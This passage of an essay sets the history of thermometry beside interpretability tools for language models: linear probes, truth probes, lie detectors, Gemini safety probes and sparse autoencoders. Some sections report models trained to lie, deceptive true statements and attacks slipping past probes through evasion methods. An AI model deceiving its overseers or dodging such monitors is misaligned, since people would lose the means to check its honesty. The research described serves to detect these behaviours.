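| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who trusted mercury would conclude that alcohol and water expand unevenly, and someone who trusted alcohol would conclude the same about mercury. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Inferring an unobservable quantity X, such as temperature, from an observable one Y, such as the height of a liquid column, requires a law X = f(Y), but testing that law requires already knowing the values of X. Žliobaitė could compare her models with true temperatures, which nobody in the eighteenth century had.

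De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and tried to calculate the true temperature of each mixture. On a scale where water boils at 80, one mixture should have been at 40.0. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. They could not find out who was right without a thermometer they already trusted.

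### How air thermometers won

In 1847, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published the results of a more modest test, which checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed when he changed something that should not matter. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C and one made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 °C. Two air thermometers filled to very different densities differed by only 0.3 degrees near 340 °C. This is a test of measurement stability, with the kind of glass or the density of the air as the acceptable variation.

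Regnault needed hardly any theory of heat for this. He assumed only that a body cannot have two temperatures at once, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Some circularity remained, because he used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in his air thermometer's thin tubes. The tubes held little air and stayed in a range where mercury and air thermometers agreed well, so any error in those readings had little effect on the result.

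The test could also have been inconclusive. A thermometer containing a sulphurous gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees near 320 °C. If thermometers of each type had agreed among themselves, Regnault would have had two consistent types that disagreed with each other, and no way to choose between them by this method. NYU quotes Chang's point that a test with so few assumptions gives more assurance when it produces a result but cannot guarantee one.

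Agreement between different types of instrument is stronger evidence. In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, which produces an electric current when the junction between its two metals is heated or cooled, and found that they agreed at low temperatures. According to NYU, the thermocouple gave −40.5 °C for the freezing point of mercury, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. The accepted value today is about −38.8 °C. Pouillet's instruments were closer to one another than to the modern value, so the spread between instruments can understate the total uncertainty.

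Theory provided a temperature scale that did not depend on how any particular substance expands, which comparing thermometers could not do. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined this absolute scale using Carnot's theory of heat engines, then revised it after James Joule's work on the conversion of energy. Joule and Thomson later connected the scale with real gases by experiment. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with the absolute scale.

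This gradual improvement of an imperfect standard is an example of Chang's epistemic iteration. NYU illustrates it with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced when mixing liquids of different temperatures. The vessel also gives off or takes up heat, so it should start at the temperature of the final mixture, which is what the experiment is meant to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the two liquids, measuring the mixture, and repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature. Suppose the liquids start at 20 and 80 °C, the right answer is 60, and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. The first result is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59, and the next two are 59.9 and 59.99. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. But the procedure removes only the error from the vessel, and a thermometer that read 2 degrees too high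 would still do so at the end.

Philosophers disagree about what this history implies. Realists hold that temperature had its structure all along, and that thermometers increasingly agreed because they responded to the same facts. Others think that making temperature measurable partly created the quantity, or at least its numerical structure. On either view, part of the difference Žliobaitė describes between physical and learned instruments is that physical measurement is more mature.

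### What learned instruments would need

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, philosophers who emphasise models place two requirements on measurement. Results should agree across instruments, environments and models, so that people can attribute them to the measured object. The assumptions behind the results should also fit background theory, so that the measured quantity is the intended one. Measurement stability covers much of the first requirement but does not address the second.

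Developers could imitate Regnault fairly cheaply by training twenty versions of the crop-burning classifier on fields from different districts, or on images from different satellites, and comparing the outputs plot by plot. Žliobaitė recommends this kind of retraining, and would accept slightly lower accuracy for a more stable model. But if all twenty versions learned from the same inspectors' labels, they could all reproduce the inspectors' mistakes. To catch those mistakes, developers would need to check the classifier against an instrument that works differently, like Pouillet's thermocouple, perhaps a smoke sensor beside the field.

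They would also need fixed points. Researchers could burn some fields on a known date and watch others to confirm they stay unburnt, choosing soils and weather that were rare in the training data. This would take more work than labelling whatever fields inspectors happen to visit, just as De Luc's four weeks with a flask took more work than simply boiling water.

The willingness to revise the standard may be the hardest thing to imitate. People first trusted devices for comparing temperatures because the readings matched their sensations of hot and cold, and later used the devices to correct those sensations. In ordinary training, any departure from a label counts as the model's error. If several classifiers with different sensors and training data contradicted an inspector's label, someone would have to re-examine the evidence for that plot and be willing to change the label.

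Theory is easier to find for some quantities than for others. The humidity formula could correct the two learned thermometers, and physics explains why charred soil is dark, but no comparable theory connects a Rwandan household's phone records with its poverty. Some psychologists are encouraged by the history of temperature. *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (Larroulet Philippi) recounts how confidence in measuring it grew gradually through links to other quantities, protection from disturbances and successful predictions. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) argues that tests of the sense of smell face the same kinds of problems as physical measurements and that epistemic iteration addresses both. The psychologist Joel Michell replies that temperature turned out to be a quantity, but other properties that come in degrees may not. The same doubt applies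 to the ability of an AI system.

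## Linear probes on a neural network's activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "noun" or "true statement", from the activations in one layer of a neural network. Its input comes from inside another model, whereas the two learned thermometers took theirs from a box of sensors at the roadside. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) suggests thinking of probes as thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. It allows these "measuring instruments" to have trainable parameters, as long as the instruments do not influence the network.

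### What Alain and Bengio measured

If h is the list of activations in a layer, the probe's output is

softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are the probe's weights and constants, and softmax turns the scores for the possible labels into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two labels, the probe needs only one score, s = w·h + b, and outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose a layer has activations 2 and −1, and the probe has weights 1.5 and 0.5 and constant −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the output is 0.82.

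To train the probe, researchers run the network on examples with known labels and record the activations. They then adjust W and b, but not the network's own parameters, to reduce the average of −ln p, where p is the probe's output for the correct label. If the probe gives one of two labels 0.82, the loss is 0.2 when that label is correct and 1.7 when the other is. The probe's loss is convex, so training it can't get stuck in a poor solution because of its random starting values, as training a neural network can.

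Alain and Bengio put probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the photographs wrong. The error rate was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. This regularity surprised them, because training had optimized only the final layer's output. They also built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. It learned to classify handwritten digits, but probes showed that the first half contributed nothing useful.

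In these experiments the reading is the probe's error over a set of images, and it describes a layer. Many later researchers have instead used the probe's output for a single input as the reading, for example to decide whether one sentence is a lie. The comparison with a thermometer is easier to defend when the reading describes a layer, because the error of the best linear classifier is well defined once someone has specified the images and the categories. The definition of a lie has to come from somewhere else.

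### Information that is present, easy to extract or in use

Suppose a probe labels the words of a text as nouns, verbs and so on with 97% accuracy. This could mean that the activations contain part-of-speech information, that they contain it in an easily extracted form, or that the network uses it, and each of these is a different measurand.

Alain and Bengio wrote that inserting probes amounts to asking whether information about some factor is present in a part of the network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that, taken literally, this question needs no probe. They define the information that the activations R hold about a label T as

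I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The network computes the activations from the sentence S, and computation cannot add information about the label, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This holds for every label, and even for a network with random parameters if each sentence produces different activations.

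A probe can give only a lower bound on this information, because it may miss some of it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They used this approach to estimate how much information the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, contain about words' parts of speech in eleven languages. For English, the activations reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, so they contain at least about 3.38 bits of information. They also tested fastText, which represents a word by the same numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as these numbers, yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.29 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these contradictions to the limited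 training data. Even their powerful probes were therefore partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

Alain and Bengio anticipated much of this objection. They printed a photograph of a lion next to a block of computer code that holds more information, and pointed out that only the photograph could be read in time to save someone's life. In their view, networks put information into a form that is convenient for computation. The objection therefore refutes the claim that probes discover whether information is present, but not claims about how easy it is to extract.

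Ease of extraction depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data. This alone does not prevent measurement. Chemists can measure how much salt dissolves in a litre of water at 20 °C, even though the value would be different for alcohol. But they state the solvent and the temperature, whereas Pimentel and colleagues knew of only one possible attempt to define ease of extraction precisely.

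### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed because of what it has itself learned. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe can fit any labels for up to 4,097 inputs, except in special cases. Researchers therefore test probes on new inputs, but a probe that has memorised which words are usually nouns will do well on new sentences too.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to detect such memorising by a probe. In their control task for parts of speech, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so that "love" might have tag 17 wherever it appears. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

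They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so

selectivity = 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

With a small neural network as the probe, the figures were 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. This probe is slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words.

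Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The figures below are for linear probes. The untrained layers had random parameters, but their input was ELMo's trained representations of single words.

| Activations | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's first layer are more accurate than probes on its second, which are hardly more accurate than probes on untrained layers. But probes on the second layer are clearly the most selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, so that a probe there relies more on memorization. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Thermometers are somewhat similar, since the readings of Regnault's mercury thermometers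 depended on their glass.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a list of words with their tags. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which gives the language model the task in a prompt, got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the misleading result to the assumption that random tags prevent the network's representations from contributing to the control task.

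One alternative, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to measure the length in bits of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message must also convey the probe in some form, so a probe that memorises thousands of words makes it longer. According to the paper, this method avoids the tuning of probe settings that selectivity requires.

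*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This claims too much, because random tags for words test for only one shortcut, and other shortcuts need other controls. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. To check this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes scored higher than their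 controls. The average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, which is large given that guessing scores 0.5.

### Altering the probed direction

None of these controls show that the network uses the information. To find out, researchers have to intervene while the network is running. The weights w of a two-label probe define a direction in the space of activations. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it from the activations or push them along it:

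- removal: h′ = h − (u·h)u
- addition: h′ = h + αu

The later layers then continue from h′, and the researchers check whether the network's output changes. Another method, patching, replaces some activations with ones recorded from a different input. Marks and Tegmark used patching in 2023 to find where language models store information about whether a statement is true. They found it at the statement's last token (a token is a piece of text), so Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler placed their probes there in *Truth is Universal* (2024). According to the forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, several studies have identified single directions for concepts such as refusal and honesty, and researchers can use such a direction to control what a model writes.

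These tests can be hard to interpret. If removing a direction changes nothing, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Bürger and colleagues removed two truth-related directions from recorded activations for statements about cities, and a new linear classifier could still separate true statements from false ones, probably using features specific to that topic. If removal does change the output, the direction may have carried other information that the output depends on.

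Pushing the activations along the probed direction can also mislead. If the network instead uses a direction at 60 degrees to the probed one, a push of 10 units still moves the activations 5 units along the direction it uses, so the output may change even though the network doesn't use the probed direction. A large push can produce activations that no real input would cause, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

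A probe could measure a feature that the network ignores, just as a thermometer can measure a room's temperature even if nothing else in the room responds to it. An intervention is necessary only for claims about what the network does with the feature. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make such a claim in *Understanding Large Language Models*. They infer from the probes of Bürger and colleagues that a model already determines in its early to middle layers whether a statement is true, even when its answer is wrong. The probes show that a linear classifier can extract this information from those layers, but Bürger and colleagues left the effects of interventions on the model's output for future work.

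### Truth probes and negation

A truth probe is trained to separate true statements from false ones. If it worked reliably, people could use it to detect when a language model was lying. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations and reported high accuracy. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested this classifier and a method by Burns and colleagues, and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell had trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and it failed on statements containing "not".

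Bürger and colleagues found a simple geometrical explanation. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G always points from false to true, while t_P reverses when the statement contains "not". True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and this is roughly what a probe learns if it sees only affirmative statements. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The gap between them, as seen by that probe, is proportional to

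(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P have the same length, the gap disappears and the probe performs no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the probe tends to classify true negated statements as false.

Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to separate t_G from t_P. Bürger and colleagues did this for LLaMA3-8B, a fairly small language model, and used t_G in a new probe. On topics left out of the training data, the new probe was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary linear probe. The new probe also worked well on German statements and on statements joined with "and" or "or", though the training data contained neither.

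They then had the model play roles, such as an estate agent who is asked about pests in a house with hidden termites. On the model's replies, the new probe was right 93.8% of the time and the ordinary one 79%. The two probes had been about equally accurate on new topics, so this gap is another failure of measurement stability. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand, and the percentages cover only the 104 that were clearly truthful or clearly lies, so accuracy on the full set could be lower.

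### From truth to belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the methods they tested would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. One such reason is that the labels record whether a statement is true, but whether the model is lying depends on what it takes to be true. For simple facts, such as which country a city is in, a statement's truth usually coincides with what the model takes to be true and with other properties, such as agreement with what most people write. A probe trained on such facts could respond to any of these properties with much the same accuracy. The properties no longer coincide when the model is mistaken or when most people are.

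In a summary of their paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann call whether models have beliefs largely an empirical question and argue that a system often needs to track the truth to achieve other goals. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) provides some evidence on this question. It asked models related questions about the same facts and found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. Consistency suggests a stable belief and can be checked without a probe, though a model that always told the same lie would also be consistent.

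*Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on models whose beliefs the researchers had first tried to verify. They trained 13 models to lie and checked that each model's written reasoning expressed the opposite of what it told the user. They also tested models that they had only instructed or tempted to lie in a prompt. According to the researchers' summary, the detectors worked better on more capable models in the prompted cases, but all the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. The best detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5), but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs.

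The researchers conclude that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". They also found that many models that others had trained to lie did not clearly believe the opposite of what they said. If a probe does not flag such a model, nobody can tell whether the probe missed a lie or there was no lie to detect. De Luc likewise had no undisputed temperatures for his mixtures of hot and cold water.

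*Telling FIBS* (2026) narrows the measurand by aiming to detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. It reports that this is enough to catch many of the most obvious kinds of misbehaviour. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something, but in some of its cases the conversation itself establishes what the model believes. For example, if a model has just read that a test failed and then reports that it passed, one can call the report a knowing falsehood without a theory of machine belief.

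This definition leaves out misleading statements that are true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three openly available models and found that some could reliably deceive in this way. A perfect detector of falsehoods would miss such deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) lists role-play among the situations where lie detectors fail. When a model plays a character who thinks the Earth is flat, its statements about the Earth are false, but whether they are lies depends on the definition. Researchers have to decide whether such statements count as lies before they can judge whether a probe's reading is right.

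### Probes for Gemini and the length of the input

A probe's readings can also change with the form of the input, even when its labels are fairly clear. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, built at Google DeepMind, that use the activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were trained without very long prompts, because including those made training 22 times as expensive. The tests included prompts with a harmful request before, after or in the middle of a large amount of harmless code. The longest prompts had about a million tokens.

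The simplest probe computes a score for every token and takes the average:

(1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Suppose a linear probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 4 and each token of ordinary code a score of −1. The average score for a 100-token request is 4. Adding 900,000 tokens of code lowers the average to −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
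|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, using the highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

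An attention probe gives more weight to some tokens than to others. Using only the highest token scores prevents low scores from diluting them, but in a million-token prompt, a few harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. Averaging the scores over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and using the highest average works well on long prompts, even without training on them.

The activations contained the information, since some probes could extract it, but the calibration of the simpler probes did not transfer to long prompts. The linear probe also missed 70% of the short attacks when Kramár and colleagues applied known methods of evading safeguards to them. Results varied between training runs, so they trained each kind of probe from 100 random starts and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

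Despite these problems, Google has deployed such probes. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that judges every prompt, and doubtful cases can be passed to such a model. For this purpose, a probe only needs low error rates on the prompts it actually receives, whether or not its direction represents "cyberattack" in any deeper sense. Using a probe to learn what a model believes requires stronger evidence about what the direction represents.

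### Where the comparison with a thermometer holds

Probes do very well on causation, because the activations determine the probe's output through a formula that anyone can inspect. A probe also disturbs its target less than a thermometer does, because it works on a copy of the activations. Alain and Bengio noted, however, that a probe becomes invasive if developers use its results to train the network. Keller and Eisenmann compare probes with a method in neuroscience that applies linear classifiers to brain scans. Each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can record every activation in a network exactly.

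Under Boge's strict criterion, the probe would be only an aid to inference, but so would the chip in a digital thermometer. A more reasonable question is whether the recorded activations and the probe together measure the property that the label names.

The main doubt is that people supply the labels. A defender of probes can reply that people also chose a thermometer's scale, but its readings don't require their further judgment. Likewise, a trained probe's output depends only on the activations. There is also evidence that the labels did not create the pattern. Bürger and colleagues' truth direction worked for kinds of statement absent from the probe's training data, and they found a similar two-dimensional structure in models from several developers. Those models had probably learned from much the same texts, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but it would be a strange coincidence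 if the direction had nothing to do with truth.

Even so, on present evidence, a sceptic is right to deny that the probe measures belief. Thermometer makers can reproduce their fixed points and check readings between them against physics and other kinds of thermometer. Truth probes are trained on statements where truth, belief and common opinion mostly agree, but people want to use them where these disagree. The training data cannot determine what a probe will do in those cases, and its performance on the models trained to lie gives little reason for confidence. Probes can still measure how easily a linear classifier can extract a label from activations, provided that researchers state the conditions and include suitable controls.

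Having more models with independently verified beliefs would make it easier to calibrate probes. Researchers can also look for directions in the activations without using labels, for example with sparse autoencoders, but people still have to decide what those directions mean.

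## Sparse autoencoders and other tools for interpreting networks

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a small number of active features. It needs no labels, so researchers can use it to look for properties they did not think of in advance. They hope the network itself uses these features, which might represent "percentage" or "legal citation". Critics suspect that many of the features are artifacts of the autoencoder.

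### Encoder, features and decoder

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer represents more features than it has activations, with each feature having its own direction in activation space and only a few features active at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) express the layer's activations as a sum of these directions, most of them with a strength of zero. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions and their strengths.

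The encoder computes the strengths z from the activations h:

z = f(W h + b)

W and b are weights and constants, and f turns negative values into zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds up the results:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

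The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes using many features or large strengths, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ rebuild the activations exactly. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 with two features and 0.5 with one, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also biases the reading, because a strength of 4.95 for d₃ gives a slightly lower loss than the correct 5, just as least squares made hot days come out too cool. TopK autoencoders avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

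Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google with 2,304 activations per token in each layer. Their autoencoders had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time, depending on the setting.

### One feature and its label

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The encoder computes the strength of each feature for every token in a text, but this calculation doesn't give the features a meaning.

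Researchers interpret a feature in a separate step, by collecting passages in which it is active and having a language model generate a candidate label from them. For this feature, the label was "Percent symbols marking numerical values representing proportions or rates". To test the label, they give it to a language model with 100 passages in which the feature was active and 100 in which it was not, and the model predicts which are which. The label scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. The average over all features was 0.72.

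Anyone with the autoencoder can recalculate the feature's strengths and get the same numbers. The feature's label is an inference from a sample of passages, and its score measures only how well it predicts when the feature is active. If nearly all the rates in the passages were written with a percent sign, the labels "percent sign" and "rate" would score about equally well. The score also doesn't measure whether the network uses the feature.

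### Networks with random weights

A chemist who measures lead in drinking water also tests a blank, a sample of pure water. If the instrument detects lead in the blank, the chemist can't trust its other readings. Interpretability researchers have used networks with random weights as blanks, because such networks have learned nothing.

An early test of this kind concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of a photograph that most influence a network's output. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights in 2018 and found that the maps could still look plausible. The 2025 paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found signals in parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to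 respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many parts of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and a threshold of 5%, about 50 will pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a randomised version of BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the network's activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, though a standard correction for multiple tests removes this result. But a probe on the same random network also did better than guessing. The paper warns that some effects are well above chance but no larger than in a random network, so it recommends using random networks as the comparison.

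*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders for Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders for copies of those models whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers. Another language model wrote and tested labels for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. The label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the trained version scored better for the smallest.

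They also ran a control in which the trained network received a new set of random numbers for each occurrence of a word, so "dog" was different every time. The label scores fell almost to chance.

The control is closer to the chemist's pure water than the random networks are. A random network still receives real text and converts each word to the same numbers every time, so it can really contain a feature for the word "dog". Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may be accurately describing a random network's simple processing. Although their experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the features are illusions, it strongly supports the conclusion that a feature can have a high label score without the network having learned it.

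The variety of tokens that features responded to did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess games in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

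### Repeating the training

Researchers can test whether an autoencoder's features are repeatable by training it again from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did this with the same texts in the same order. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

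The two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two larger ones for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

The percent-sign feature had a counterpart in the second autoencoder with a similarity of 0.75 and nearly the same label. But the counterpart of a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court case citations had a similarity of only 0.10, although the original feature's label scored 0.865. So a feature can be easy to label in one training run and missing from another.

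Earlier studies reported more consistent results across training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to the random start, and Paulo and Belrose cite work that found more than 90% overlap on the language model GPT-2. They point out that those autoencoders were smaller and used a penalty instead of TopK. Both differences increased the overlap in their own tests.

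In another case, autoencoders may have agreed because they shared a starting point. Other researchers had used a public collection of autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The team at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random numbers. The matches may therefore be no better evidence of accuracy than agreement between two thermometers with the same misprinted scale.

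Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. Only the decoder directions had to match, which is a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

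Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space, which each run divides up differently. Suppose the region has four dimensions. One run might use the four axes as its features, and another the directions

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½)

Either set can be used to describe every point in the region. But the cosine between any axis and any of these directions is ½ or −½, so the runs share no features at a cosine threshold of 0.7.

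This explains how two training runs can give different features without either being wrong. It also limits what researchers can measure, because an individual unstable feature depends on chance during training, while the stable features and the region as a whole come close to what Žliobaitė calls measurement stability. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

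### Known answers and random competitors

Calibrating an autoencoder would require activations with known features, and the features of real language models aren't known. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, of which about 20 were active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with the correct numbers of total and active features. A feature counted as recovered if some direction in the autoencoder had a high cosine similarity with it.

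| Type of autoencoder | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic case with rare features, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered mainly the most common features. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The near-perfect result for TopK shows that the method can work under favourable conditions, but nobody knows how closely a real network's activations resemble these artificial data.

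For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version the decoder's directions kept their random starting values, and in another the encoder's did. In a third, the decoder's directions could change, but their cosine with the starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above. The abstract of the paper and its introduction give these scores:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
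|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If random directions do almost as well, the tests can't show that the network itself uses the trained directions. However, the version with a minimum cosine of 0.8 isn't fully random, because it lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees during training. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, and with 73,728 directions, some will start closer. The versions with completely fixed directions are a better test of whether training matters.

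Korznikov and colleagues also cite studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders performed poorly in practical applications. Linear probes are a simpler alternative for some of these applications. Researchers at Anthropic still work on sparse autoencoders, and the company's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new variant. They can be valuable for exploring a network even if many of their features would not reappear in another training run.

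### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a newer tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in a middle layer influence the words the model might write now or later. The calculation itself produces words, so nobody has to label anything.

Suppose that increasing one activation by 0.01 raises the model's score for the word "done" by 0.03 in one prompt and by 0.01 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Gurnee and colleagues calculate such averages for a whole layer over 1,000 prompts and collect them in a matrix J. For new activations h, the lens gives

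softmax(U · norm(J h))

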